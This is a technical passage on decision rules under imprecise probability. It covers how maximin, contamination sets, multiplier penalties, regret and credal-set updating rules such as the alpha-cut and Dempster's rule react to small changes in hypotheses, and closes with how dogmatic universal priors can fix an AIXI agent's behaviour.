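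Under maximin, the new model is added to the credal set without a weight. The old models assign probability 0 to an outcome to which the new one assigns probability 1, so the Hausdorff distance between the old and new sets is 1, the largest possible. The lower expectation of A falls from 1 to −100, and the agent switches to B. An agent using minimax regret also switches, because the largest regret is now 100.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

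The switch loses only 0.5 if the new model is false, but maximin would still choose B if B always yielded −99, and the agent would then lose 100 units under every model it had previously believed. Adding hypotheses can also make the agent less cautious. If someone adds another model, under which B yields −200 and A yields 1, maximin returns to A. *Playing it Safe* (2023) makes the general point that new beliefs under which the safe action is especially bad can lead a maximin agent away from safety. Whoever chooses the hypotheses can therefore largely determine what the agent does.

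Removing a hypothesis can be just as harmful. In *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, Cheng (2026) imagines a streaming service that can recommend a film aggressively or mildly. An aggressive recommendation is worth 2 if the user likes the film and −1 otherwise, while a mild one is worth ½ if the user likes it and 0 otherwise. The service considers two possibilities: either every user likes the film with probability 1/3, or each user likes it with a probability of 3/5 or 1 that may differ between users. The worst case is 1/3, where the mild recommendation has an expected value of 1/6 and the aggressive one 0, so the maximin choice is the mild recommendation.

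Suppose 1/3 is correct, and the service keeps only the hypotheses that make its data most likely. About a third of users like the film. A hypothesis that gives exactly those users probability 1, and the rest 3/5, has a likelihood of (2/5)² = 0.16 for every three users. The truth has only (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148, so the service discards it. The worst remaining case is 3/5, where the aggressive recommendation is better, by 0.8 to 0.3. The service then recommends aggressively, which is actually worth 0. Cheng proves that a method of revising the set can guarantee decisions at least as good as the original ones only if it keeps the true hypothesis. (Conditioning each member of the set on the data avoids this particular mistake but has discontinuities of its own.)

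An agent may have some idea of the new model's weight even if, as a defender of maximin can reply, nobody could justify setting it at 0.001. If the agent is confident only that the weight is at most 0.003, the lower expectation of A is 1 − 101 × 0.003 = 0.697, and maximin still selects A. The drastic response comes from allowing the new model any weight from 0 to 1.

### Limiting the influence of the worst case

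A contamination set limits that weight. Let P₀ be a reference prior and let θ be a number between 0 and 1. The set contains every mixture (1 − θ)P₀ + θQ with Q in C, so the lower expectation of a payoff f is

(1 − θ) E_P₀(f) + θ × min over Q in C of E_Q(f).

*On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2024) studies this compromise, which resembles the contamination models Huber introduced in robust statistics. One motivation is that worst-case distributions are often implausible. For example, if a shopkeeper deciding how much to stock knows only the mean and variance of demand, the worst-case distribution has just two possible levels of demand.

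In the example with A and B, suppose the new model has weight 0.001 under P₀. With θ = 0.001, A is worth 0.798 and the agent keeps it. With θ = 0.01, A is worth −0.11 and the agent switches to B. Adding any model to C, however strange, changes the lower expectation by at most θR. Like the earlier bounds, this one requires bounded payoffs.

Tsang and Shehadeh prove that the best achievable value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in θ. The optimal decisions also change gradually if the worst-case cost rises by at least τ times the squared distance from the best decisions. Near a tie between two separate actions, τ approaches zero, so the bound on the change in decisions becomes useless and the choice can jump.

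The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed another repair, the multiplier criterion. It considers every distribution but adds a penalty for departing from P₀:

V(a) = min over P of [EU_P(a) + t KL(P, P₀)] = −t log E_P₀[exp(−u(a, s)/t)].

Hashidate (2026) shows in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* that the minimising distribution is obtained by multiplying each P₀(s) by exp(−u(a, s)/t) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For A with t = 50, this raises the probability of the new model from 0.001 to about 0.0075. The expected utility of A under this distribution is 0.24 and the penalty adds 0.43, so A is worth about 0.67 and the agent keeps it. With t = 20, the probability rises to about 0.135 and A is worth about −1.88. The agent stops choosing A when t falls below about 38. As t grows, the value of A approaches its expected utility under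 P₀, which is 0.899, and as t approaches zero, it approaches −100.

A varies smoothly with the new model's weight, though the change can be very steep. A weight of 10⁻³⁰ is enough to bring A down to about −31 if t is 1. But if P₀ gives the new model no weight, A stays at 1 for every t, because the KL divergence is infinite.

A designer could instead set a hard limit on KL divergence and use the worst case within it. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) describes how t then acts as the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. The two approaches can still lead to different choices. A limit of about 0.0086 gives the same worst-case belief about A as t = 50, but there is no penalty to add back, so A is worth only 0.24 and the agent chooses B.

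Maximin and the multiplier criterion are both variational preferences, which rank actions by

min over P of [EU_P(a) + c(P)],

where c(P) is the penalty for considering P. Maximin sets c to zero inside the credal set and to infinity outside it, so adding a model lowers its penalty from infinity to zero. Suppose instead that the new model has a penalty of k, and that mixtures with the old models have proportionally smaller ones. A is then worth the smaller of 1 and k − 100. Its value falls gradually as k drops below 101, and the agent switches to B at k = 100.5.

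The penalty must apply to the new hypothesis itself. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) consider a set of models that an agent takes seriously but suspects are all slightly wrong. In their main example, an action's value is the lowest of its multiplier values, each calculated with a different model as the reference. This protects the agent against distributions close to any of the models. But if the new model joins the set of reference models, A is again worth −100, whatever t is.

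Smooth ambiguity gives each model a weight μ(P) and ranks actions by

Σ μ(P) φ(EU_P(a)),

where φ is an increasing function. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets this as calculating expected utility under each prior, transforming the results with φ and then averaging them. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes disagreement among the models. In the example, each model makes the payoff of A certain. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/t), A is therefore worth the same as under the multiplier criterion, once converted back to units of utility. When the models leave payoffs uncertain, an agent may want one penalty for doubting each model and another for doubting the weights. Hashidate proves that the two combine into a single KL penalty only if their coefficients are equal.

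*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) gives conditions under which smooth ambiguity stays uniformly close to expected utility under the average prior. No such conditions are available for maximin.

The last column of the following table gives the weight of the new model in the reference prior at which each rule switches from A to B:

| Rule | Value of A at weight 0.001 | Choice | Switches to B above |
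|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.899 | A | 0.0050 |
| Contamination, θ = 0.001 | 0.798 | A | 0.0040 |
| Contamination, θ = 0.01 | −0.11 | B | always chooses B |
| Multiplier, t = 50 | 0.67 | A | 0.0015 |
| Multiplier, t = 20 | −1.88 | B | 0.00016 |
| Maximin | −100 | B | always chooses B |

The contamination and multiplier rules make the value smooth, but the choice still has a switching point, either in the weight or in θ. Both rules also need a reference prior, which the defenders of maximin wanted to avoid. This prior need not be precise, because the agent only has to know which side of the switching point the weight is on. Someone must also choose θ or t, and the table shows how much depends on that choice.

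### Regret and options nobody takes

Minimax regret is sensitive to the list of actions as well as the list of hypotheses. In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot has fallen down some stairs and broken either 1 or 10 of its 1,000 cupcakes. It can continue, go back for new ones, or open the box and check. Its credal set includes certainty of either outcome, so the largest expected regret of an action is its largest regret in either state. The last two columns show this number before and after the robot gains a fourth option, which doubles the stakes of continuing:

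| Option | 1 broken | 10 broken | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| Double the stakes | 20,000 | −20,000 | | 20,000 |

The robot first chooses to check. When the fourth option appears, it continues without checking, although it never takes the new option. The new option raises the best possible result with one broken cupcake by 10,000, so every other option's regret in that state rises by 10,000. The regret from continuing rises to 10,000, the same as with ten broken cupcakes, so its largest regret doesn't change. The largest regret from checking nearly triples. Someone can therefore get the robot to skip the check by offering it a gamble that it will refuse.

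An agent using maximin goes back in both cases, because the worst result of each action does not depend on which other actions are available. Under a single prior, adding an option raises the expected regret of every existing action by the same amount, so it cannot change their ranking.

Halpern and Leung suggest weighting the regrets. Each distribution gets a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one at 1, and the agent multiplies each expected regret by that distribution's weight before taking the maximum. In the example with A and B, if the old models have weight 1 and the new model has weight 0.001, the largest weighted regret is 0.1005 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent keeps A. It switches when the new model's weight reaches 0.5/100.5, which corresponds to the odds at which the Bayesian switches. Weighting removes the overreaction to new hypotheses, but the choice can still depend on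 options that nobody takes.

### Permissive rules and indecision

Once the new model is added to the credal set, E-admissibility and maximality permit both A and B instead of only A. Under either rule, adding a hypothesis, however far-fetched, can permit new actions but cannot forbid any that were already permitted. Troffaes notes that more precise beliefs leave fewer options under these rules, whereas maximin usually selects a single action even under complete ignorance.

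The set of permitted actions can still change abruptly. If the machine's probability of harm lies between 0.05 and 0.099, only continuing is permitted. If the upper limit rises to 0.101, pausing is permitted too. Continuing remains permitted until the lower limit exceeds 0.1, so for a wide range of beliefs the rule does not choose between them.

An agent that has to act needs a further rule for choosing among the permitted actions, and that rule may reintroduce the jump. Choosing the permitted action with the highest lower expectation is equivalent to maximin, since some maximin action is always permitted. Alternatively, the machine could keep doing what it was doing until that is no longer permitted. It would then switch less often, and small fluctuations around 0.1 would not make it alternate between continuing and pausing. But two machines with identical beliefs could act differently because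 of their histories, and a machine that was already continuing would keep going even if the probability of harm might be as high as 0.9, provided it might also be just below 0.1.

People disagree about whether this much freedom is acceptable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, calls maximality a natural generalisation of maximising expected value and asks those who reject it to explain why. Bradley, whose doctoral thesis applies credal sets to climate decisions, discusses both permissive rules and reaches largely negative conclusions, holding that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult. If a designer needs the agent to choose B, a rule that permits B is not enough, because it may also permit A.

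## Updating sets of probabilities

When evidence arrives, an agent with a credal set has to revise the whole set. The usual update rules can turn an arbitrarily small difference between two credal sets into a large one, even with bounded payoffs and finitely many states.

Robustness is a large part of the case for credal sets. In *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, Cattaneo (2013) describes it as seemingly the principal argument for preferring imprecise probabilities to Bayesian statistics. But Cattaneo points out that someone who replaces a probability with an interval must still choose two endpoints precisely. The method is robust only if small changes to those endpoints have small effects.

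### Conditioning every member

Let C be the credal set and B the evidence. The basic procedure is to condition each distribution in C on B and then take the smallest expectation among the results:

inf over P in C of E_P(f | B).

Conditioning on B is undefined for members of C that give B probability zero. There are two standard ways to deal with them:

- Natural extension gives up all prior opinions if the lower probability of B is zero. The updated set then contains every distribution on B, so the lower expectation of f is its smallest value on B.
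- Regular extension discards the members that give B probability zero and conditions the rest. It falls back on complete ignorance only if every member gives B probability zero.

Natural extension and regular extension differ only when some distributions in the credal set give the evidence positive probability but its lower probability is zero. Suppose the continue-or-pause machine's credal set includes one distribution under which the alarm never sounds. If the alarm sounds, natural extension allows any probability of harm from 0 to 1, while regular extension drops that distribution and conditions the rest on the alarm.

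Cattaneo gives a simple example in which both rules jump. A quantity X can be 1, 2 or 3, and the agent knows only that its expectation is at least x. The agent then learns that X is not 2. If the three values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expectation is 2 + p₃ − p₁, so the credal set contains every distribution with p₃ − p₁ ≥ x − 2. After the evidence, the expectation under each member becomes

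2 + (p₃ − p₁) / (p₁ + p₃).

If x is above 2, the numerator is at least x − 2 and the denominator is at most 1, so the lower expectation stays at x. If x is below 2, the set contains a distribution that gives probability 2 − x to the value 1 and the rest to 2. Conditioning moves all its probability to 1, so the lower expectation is 1. At exactly x = 2, regular extension gives 2 and natural extension gives 1.

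Lowering x from 2 to 1.999 moves the credal set by a Hausdorff distance of at most 0.001, measured with total variation, but under regular extension the updated lower expectation of X falls from 2 to 1. A maximin agent that can exchange X for a sure payment of 1.5 therefore keeps X when x is 2 and takes the payment when x is 1.999.

The distribution responsible for the drop gives probability 0.001 to the value 1 and 0.999 to the value 2. The evidence that X is not 2 almost refutes this distribution, but after conditioning it counts as much as one that was certain X would not be 2. A Bayesian who put weights on the distributions in the set would have cut this one's weight by a factor of 1,000.

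Cattaneo proves that both rules are continuous wherever the lower probability of the evidence is positive, but can be discontinuous where only the upper probability is positive. Continuity in the first case follows from the earlier bound on posteriors. If every member of one credal set gives the evidence B a probability of at least β, and a second set is a distance h away, the updated sets are at most h/β apart. With β = 0.1 and h = 0.001, they are at most 0.01 apart. The bound does not apply when β = 0.

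Updating a single prior is unstable only when the prior assigns the evidence a low probability, but a credal set can jump even when many of its members assign the evidence a high probability. One member that assigns it a low probability is enough to cause the jump.

### Learning from unreliable reports

Cattaneo's second example is about predicting whether a tenth trial will succeed when seven of the first nine are reported as successes. Each member of the credal set has a beta distribution over the success rate, with the weight of a single observation and a mean t strictly between 0 and 1. If reports are never wrong, the probability of success on the tenth trial is (7 + t)/10 under each member, so the lower probability under regular extension is 0.7.

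If each report is wrong with probability ε, the lower probability that the next trial succeeds is 0 for every positive ε. For example, when ε = 0.01, the member of the set with t = 10⁻¹⁵ makes it almost certain that no trial ever succeeds. Under this member, the probability of nine failures of which seven are misreported is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³, and the total probability of all the explanations that involve a real success is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. After the reports, the odds are about 2,400 to 1 in favour of seven errors, and the probability that the next trial succeeds is about 0.0003. Smaller values of t bring this probability as close to 0 as we like.

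The credal sets with and without errors are nearly identical. For each t, the two distributions over trials and reports differ by at most the probability that at least one report is wrong, which is no more than 10ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the sets are at most 0.00001 apart, yet the lower probability falls from 0.7 to 0. Natural extension avoids this jump only by giving 0 at ε = 0 as well, so the agent learns nothing from perfect reports either.

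The underlying result comes from *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009). A latent variable can be observed only indirectly, as a disease is through a test. Suppose a credal set of priors over an unknown proportion θ allows the expectation of some continuous function f(θ) to be anything from the minimum of f to its maximum. Piatti and colleagues prove that if the probability of the data is continuous in θ and never zero, the expectation of f can still be anything in that range after updating on the data.

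The proof uses priors in the set that put nearly all their probability where f is close to its maximum. The data have some positive probability there, so they can shift the odds against that region only by a finite factor. However large that factor is, some prior in the set is extreme enough that its posterior still puts nearly all its probability in the region. The same argument applies at the minimum.

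For example, suppose doctors test 1,000 people for a disease, the test errs 1% of the time in either direction, and 300 results are positive. If nobody has the disease, all 300 positives are false, which multiplies the probability of the data by 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. That factor is still greater than zero, so the lower probability that the next person is ill stays at 0. The upper probability stays at 1 because all 700 negatives could also be false. Testing more people or improving the test does not help unless some kind of error becomes strictly impossible. Normally distributed noise in readings prevents learning in the same way, although such noise removed a discontinuity in the earlier sensor example.

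Piatti and colleagues give exact conditions for when the upper probability leaves 1 and the lower probability leaves 0, for the beta priors and their generalisation to more than two categories. The upper probability of a category falls below 1 only after an observation that is impossible under that category. The lower probability rises above 0 only after an observation that is possible under that category and impossible under every other. If a test never gives false positives but sometimes misses the disease, one positive result raises the lower probability of illness above 0, but no number of negative results lowers the upper probability below 1.

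An obvious response is to exclude the extreme priors, but Piatti and colleagues explain that this means giving up near-ignorance. A near-ignorant set leaves the probability of every category completely open. It treats all categories alike, and its probabilities do not depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A single prior spread evenly over a list of states does depend on that division, which is why redescribing benign conditions could change the machine's choice. Piatti and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to accept the loss of near-ignorance.

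*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* shows that updating a credal set over a compact parameter space is continuous when the likelihood is continuous and strictly positive. Piatti and colleagues prove that a near-ignorant agent learns nothing under the same condition, so continuity alone would not help such an agent.

### Discarding members that the data nearly refute

Cattaneo's fix is the alpha-cut rule. Let α be a number between 0 and 1, and let U be the highest probability that any member of the set assigns to the evidence. The rule discards every member that assigns the evidence a probability below αU and conditions the rest on the evidence.

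In the first example, some members are certain that X is not 2, so U = 1 and the rule keeps the members with p₁ + p₃ ≥ α. For x between 2 − α and 2, the updated lower expectation is

2 − (2 − x)/α.

The updated expectation is 1 for smaller x and x for larger x. (Cattaneo's text gives the lower plateau as 0, a misprint, since X is never below 1.) A line with slope 1/α has replaced the jump at x = 2. With α = 0.1, lowering x from 2 to 1.999 lowers the updated expectation from 2 to 1.99. The agent that can exchange X for 1.5 now does so only when x is below 1.95. Its action still changes abruptly at that point, but the value of keeping X changes continuously.

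In the second example, Cattaneo uses α = 0.01. The member with t = 10⁻¹⁵ no longer counts, because the best members give the reports a probability of more than 0.08. A related calculation in Cattaneo (2013), in *Continuous updating rules for imprecise probabilities*, has seven successes in ten trials and priors with the weight of two observations. The lower probabilities of another success are:

| Error rate | 7 of 9, regular extension | 7 of 9, alpha-cut | 7 of 10, regular extension | 7 of 10, alpha-cut |
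|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.583 | 0.585 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.704 | 0 | 0.584 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.718 | 0 | 0.581 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.727 | 0 | 0.567 |

The lower probability can rise with the error rate because errors pull the reported frequency towards one half, so a reported frequency of 7/9 suggests a higher true frequency. Errors also weaken the evidence, which pushes the lower probability down.

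The alpha-cut rule also lets an agent learn even if it starts in complete ignorance. If the agent with 300 positive tests starts with every possible prior over the proportion of people who are ill, a cut at α = 0.01 puts the probability that the next person is ill between about 0.25 and 0.34.

Cattaneo proves that the rule is continuous whenever at least one member gives the evidence positive probability. The sharp threshold does not cause a new jump when members cross it and drop out, because a credal set is convex. The set therefore also contains mixtures of a member just below the threshold with a little of the best member, and some of these mixtures lie above the threshold and close to the excluded member. For α = 0.1 and U close to 1, the proof implies that two nearby credal sets a distance h apart have updated sets at most about 22h apart. The bound grows as α or U shrinks, so evidence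 that is improbable under every member remains a problem, as it is for a single prior.

One of the rule's two drawbacks is that the result can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose an agent knows nothing about which of two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, is true, so its credal set contains every prior over them. A first report has probability 0.9 under H₁ and 0.3 under H₂, and a second, independent report has these probabilities reversed. With α = 0.5, the probability of H₂ ranges from 0 to 0.5 after the first report and from 0 to 0.75 after the second. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, the final range is 0.25 to 1. If they arrive together, they favour neither hypothesis and the range is 0 to 1.

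The agent can avoid this by recording how well each member has predicted all the evidence so far, and discarding members only when it needs to make a decision. Cattaneo shows that updating these records is also continuous. However, the agent must then store a likelihood for every member as well as the credal set.

The other drawback is a loss of coherence between the agent's opinions before and after the evidence. Cattaneo notes that no rule can always preserve this coherence while also being continuous and learning from complete ignorance. An incoherent agent may accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens.

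In *Updating confidence in beliefs*, Hill (2022) proposes a related rule for an agent that holds nested credal sets, with larger sets for opinions it holds more confidently. At each confidence level, the agent discards distributions that gave the evidence too low a probability. The threshold is stricter at lower confidence levels, because data support only weak conclusions with high confidence. Hill suggests that if a new drug cures 75 of 100 patients, an investor can be highly confident that the cure rate is at least 0.25 but less confident that it is at least 0.60.

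Hill's thresholds can reject every distribution at a level, whereas the alpha-cut always keeps the best one. With Hill's thresholds, an investor with one precise model of the stock market can therefore abandon it after a crash that was nearly impossible under the model, and fall back on a wider set of models. This is a sensible response to surprise, but a fixed threshold reintroduces a discontinuity. With a threshold of 0.05, the investor keeps a model that gave the crash a probability of 0.0501 and drops one that gave it 0.0499.

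### Dilation and Dempster's rule

Even where updating is continuous, an agent's opinions can become less precise no matter what the evidence turns out to be. This is called dilation. *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) describes two tosses of a fair coin that may depend on each other in an unknown way. Each toss lands heads with probability 1/2, but the probability that both land heads may be anything from 0 to 1/2. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 1/2. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that probability may be anything from 0 to 1.

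Dilation is a large difference between an agent's opinions before and after the evidence, whereas a discontinuity is a large difference between the updated opinions of two agents who started with similar opinions. The coin example involves dilation but not a discontinuity, because each outcome of the first toss has probability 1/2 under every member of the set. If the agent knew that the probability of two heads was between 0.249 and 0.251, the updated probability of heads on the second toss would lie between 0.498 and 0.502.

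The opposite pattern, in which every possible outcome narrows the interval from both ends, cannot occur when an agent conditions every member of a credal set on an experiment with finitely many outcomes. The member that gives an event its lowest prior probability has conditional probabilities that average to that prior. At least one of them is therefore no higher than the prior, and the corresponding outcome does not raise the interval's lower end.

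Rules that give narrower intervals can violate this. Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, calculates the updated upper probability of an event A as

sup P(A and B) / sup P(B).

The numerator and denominator may come from different distributions. Each changes by at most h when the credal set moves by h, so the ratio is continuous as long as some member gives B positive probability. Cattaneo notes that the alpha-cut rule approaches Dempster's rule as α approaches 1, for finite state spaces and credal sets that come from belief functions. As α approaches 0, it approaches regular extension.

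Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare such rules on the puzzle of the three prisoners. One of the three, chosen at random, will be spared. Prisoner 1 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is the one who will be spared, the guard could have named either of the others. Let δ be the unknown probability that the guard names prisoner 2 in that case. Prisoner 1 then survives with probability

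δ / (1 + δ),

which lies between 0 and 1/2. Conditioning every member gives this whole interval, and it gives the same interval if the guard names prisoner 3, so the original probability of 1/3 dilates. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 in both cases. A third rule, the geometric rule, divides the smallest probabilities instead of the largest and gives 0 in both cases.

An agent that uses Dempster's rule can lose money for certain. It might hold a ticket that pays 1 if prisoner 1 survives. Before the guard speaks, it values the ticket at 1/3 and will sell it for 0.35. Afterwards it values the ticket at 1/2, whichever prisoner the guard names, and will buy it back for 0.45. The alpha-cut rule has the same problem here if α is above 3/4. With α = 0.8, for example, it keeps only values of δ of at least 0.6. The resulting interval, 0.375 to 0.5, is entirely above 1/3 whichever prisoner the guard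 names.

Gong and Meng prove that conditioning every member avoids such sure losses, but that it never gives narrower intervals than Dempster's rule or the geometric rule. If every member gives the evidence positive probability, conditioning also cannot narrow an interval from 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance. None of the three rules both avoids sure loss and can narrow that interval.

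Gong and Meng argue that the right updating rule depends on what the evidence means. In an example from Andrew Gelman, a boxer fights a wrestler, nobody knows who is better, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness only saw that the two results agreed, the boxer's chance of having won could still be anything from 0 to 1, which is the range that regular extension gives. If the witness knows that the coin decides the fight, the answer of 1/2 from Dempster's rule is reasonable. A designer who picks an updating rule for an agent therefore also assumes something about how the agent's evidence arises.

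### Planning before the evidence

Dilation can also make an agent abandon a plan. Suppose an agent can bet on the second toss, winning 1 if it lands heads, or take a sure 0.4. Betting regardless of the first toss has an expected value of 0.5 under every probability in the set, so it is the best plan by maximin. Once the agent sees the first toss, however it lands, the bet's lower expectation is 0 and the agent takes the 0.4. Beforehand, it would therefore pay up to 0.1 not to see the first toss.

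Statisticians distinguish ex ante from conditional Gamma-minimax. Under the ex ante criterion, an agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the original credal set. Under the conditional criterion, the agent first updates the set on the evidence, then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the updated set. The two criteria agree when there is a single prior, but they can disagree when the credal set has several members, because the conditional criterion allows a different worst case after each outcome. In the coin example, the worst case after heads is that the tosses always differ, and the worst case after tails is that they always match, but no single member of the credal set combines the two.

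Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives an example in which an agent decides whether to approve a policy. A study population has an effect of −2 or 2 with equal probability, and the effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The agent also believes that the average effect in the target population is 0. A study reports the sign of the effect correctly with probability p. Approving the policy whatever the study reports has an expected loss of 0 under every prior in the set. But if the agent averages the worst-case losses it would calculate after each report, it gets

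2p − 1.

With p = 0.9, the worst expected effect is −2.4 after a bad report and 0.8 after a good one, which averages to −0.8. The worst case after a bad report is that effects in the target population are as large as possible, and after a good report that they are as small as possible. If the agent must make the same choice after either report, and approves in a tie, it approves under the ex ante criterion and rejects under the conditional one. The two criteria disagree in this way for every p above ½, even if the study is barely informative.

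Lim shows exactly when conditional reasoning keeps the original set of priors, assuming that all of them give the data the same probabilities. The credal set must fix the probability of each group of states that the data cannot distinguish, and the choice of a distribution within one group must not restrict the choice within another. The belief that the average effect is 0 breaks this condition because it links the effects after a bad study result to those after a good one. The belief that the second coin is fair breaks it in the same way. A limit on KL divergence satisfies the condition if it applies separately within each group, but generally not if it applies to the prior as a whole.

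Lim argues that an agent should use the conditional criterion only when this condition holds. When all priors give the data the same probability, the evidence cannot nearly refute one prior while supporting another, so the alpha-cut rule discards no priors. Repairing the discontinuity therefore does not remove the difference between what an agent plans before seeing the data and what it prefers afterward.

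Planning in advance, however, removes the discontinuity in value. The earlier bound of Rh on changes in a lower expectation also applies to whole policies, no matter how improbable some of the evidence is. Suppose an agent has a sure 1.5 and must decide in advance whether to exchange it for Cattaneo's X on learning that X is not 2. When x falls from 2 to 1.999, the lower expectation of the gain from planning to exchange falls from 0 to −0.0005. If the agent instead waits for the evidence and uses regular extension, the lower expectation of the gain from exchanging falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

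The change is smaller because the most pessimistic member gives the evidence a low probability. This is reasonable if we judge the agent by its average performance under each member of the credal set. But it gives much less assurance about what the agent does after improbable evidence, because even a very bad action there barely lowers the plan's value. Planning also requires the agent either to compare whole policies, whose number grows rapidly with the number of possible observations, or to use an update that preserves the plan's values, as infra-Bayesian agents do.

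## Agents with universal priors or infra-Bayesian hypotheses

Two theories of ideal agents use hypothesis sets meant to cover nearly any environment. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has a prior over every computable environment. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses hypotheses that describe some features of an environment and leave the rest open. In both theories, the agent's behaviour still depends heavily on the choice of hypotheses and their weights.

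### AIXI and its reference machine

For AIXI, an environment is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards between 0 and 1, possibly at random. Each environment's prior weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it on a reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward under ξ, the weighted mixture of all these environments. This total is scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical standard.

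A program can be short on one machine and long on another, so the weights depend on the machine. But a compiler of c bits lets one machine run another's programs by adding c bits to each, which divides their weights by at most 2ᶜ. The choice of machine therefore hardly matters for prediction. If one prior gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that another gives it, its total logarithmic loss is at most c bits higher, however long the sequence. With a 100-bit compiler and a million observations, the difference averages at most 0.0001 bits per observation.

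*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such guarantee covers actions. Its indifference prior makes all policies equally good for an agent that lives for m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. A new machine reads the first m bits of each program, reverses the agent's action at each step where the corresponding bit is 1, and runs the rest of the program on the original machine. Since the prior treats the m bits as random, the rest of the program receives random actions whatever the agent does. The rewards are then independent of the agent's choices, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is contrived, because all its programs are longer than m bits and the construction fails if the agent lives for more than m steps.

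The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. Let π be any computable policy, such as "always pause". Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ does while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal prior, because it gives every computable environment some weight. After rescaling, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε).

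While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give each observation the same probability, so observations don't change their weights in the mixture. Continuing to follow π has the same value, V, under ν, ξ and the mixture. Departing from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under the mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Whenever V is greater than ε, π's action is therefore the only optimal one.

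With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects only 0.02 from pausing forever will keep pausing. It values departing at no more than 0.0099, even if departing would actually bring the maximum reward at every step. The agent never departs, so it never discovers that hell does not exist.

Leike and Hutter's bound implies that the original machine's programs need at most 7 extra bits on the new machine when ε = 0.01. This small constant limits the damage to the agent's predictions about what it sees, and AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. But to choose an action, the agent must compare its own policy with alternatives it never tries, and its odds for those alternatives stay at 100 to 1 on hell. Another dogmatic prior can keep the agent on "always continue" in the same way, so the two priors produce opposite behaviour even though they agree up to a constant factor.

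Agreement up to a constant factor is thus too weak a notion of closeness for a theory of action. The dogmatic prior is a large change in total variation distance, because ξ and ξ′ can be almost 0.99 apart for a policy that departs from π immediately. If ν instead has a weight of only 0.001 and ξ has the rest, the threat of hell lowers the value of departing by only 0.1%, which changes the choice only when two options are nearly tied.

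If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI do the same, although random guessing would get half the bits right. An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune, because the threat concerns later rewards. Legg-Hutter intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward under a universal prior, is also sensitive to the choice of prior, since some universal prior gives even "do nothing" a nearly maximal score. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This is because, for any rival policy, some environment leads both policies to the point where they differ and from then on rewards only the original.

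Requiring short compilers does not exclude dogmatic priors, and only moves the problem to the choice of the machine from which compiler length is measured. More exploration helps an agent overcome a dogmatic prior, but exploration can be dangerous. The BayesExp agent approaches the best available value on average over time, but it must take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where the best available value may be very low. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a similar guarantee for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment from its posterior and acts as if it were real. The agent's regret grows more slowly than time if the environment always lets it recover from mistakes.

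### Missing probability as death or ignorance

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so they must stay in the mixture. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two interpretations of the missing probability.

Suppose a hypothesis gives probability ¼ to each value of the first bit. Under the usual interpretation, the missing ½ is the chance that the agent dies before seeing any bit. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance. The hypothesis then becomes a credal set in which the probability of a 1 ranges from ¼ to ¾. They value a policy by its Choquet integral, which extends expected value to probabilities that do not add up to 1. Here, the integral equals the lowest expected value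 over the credal set.

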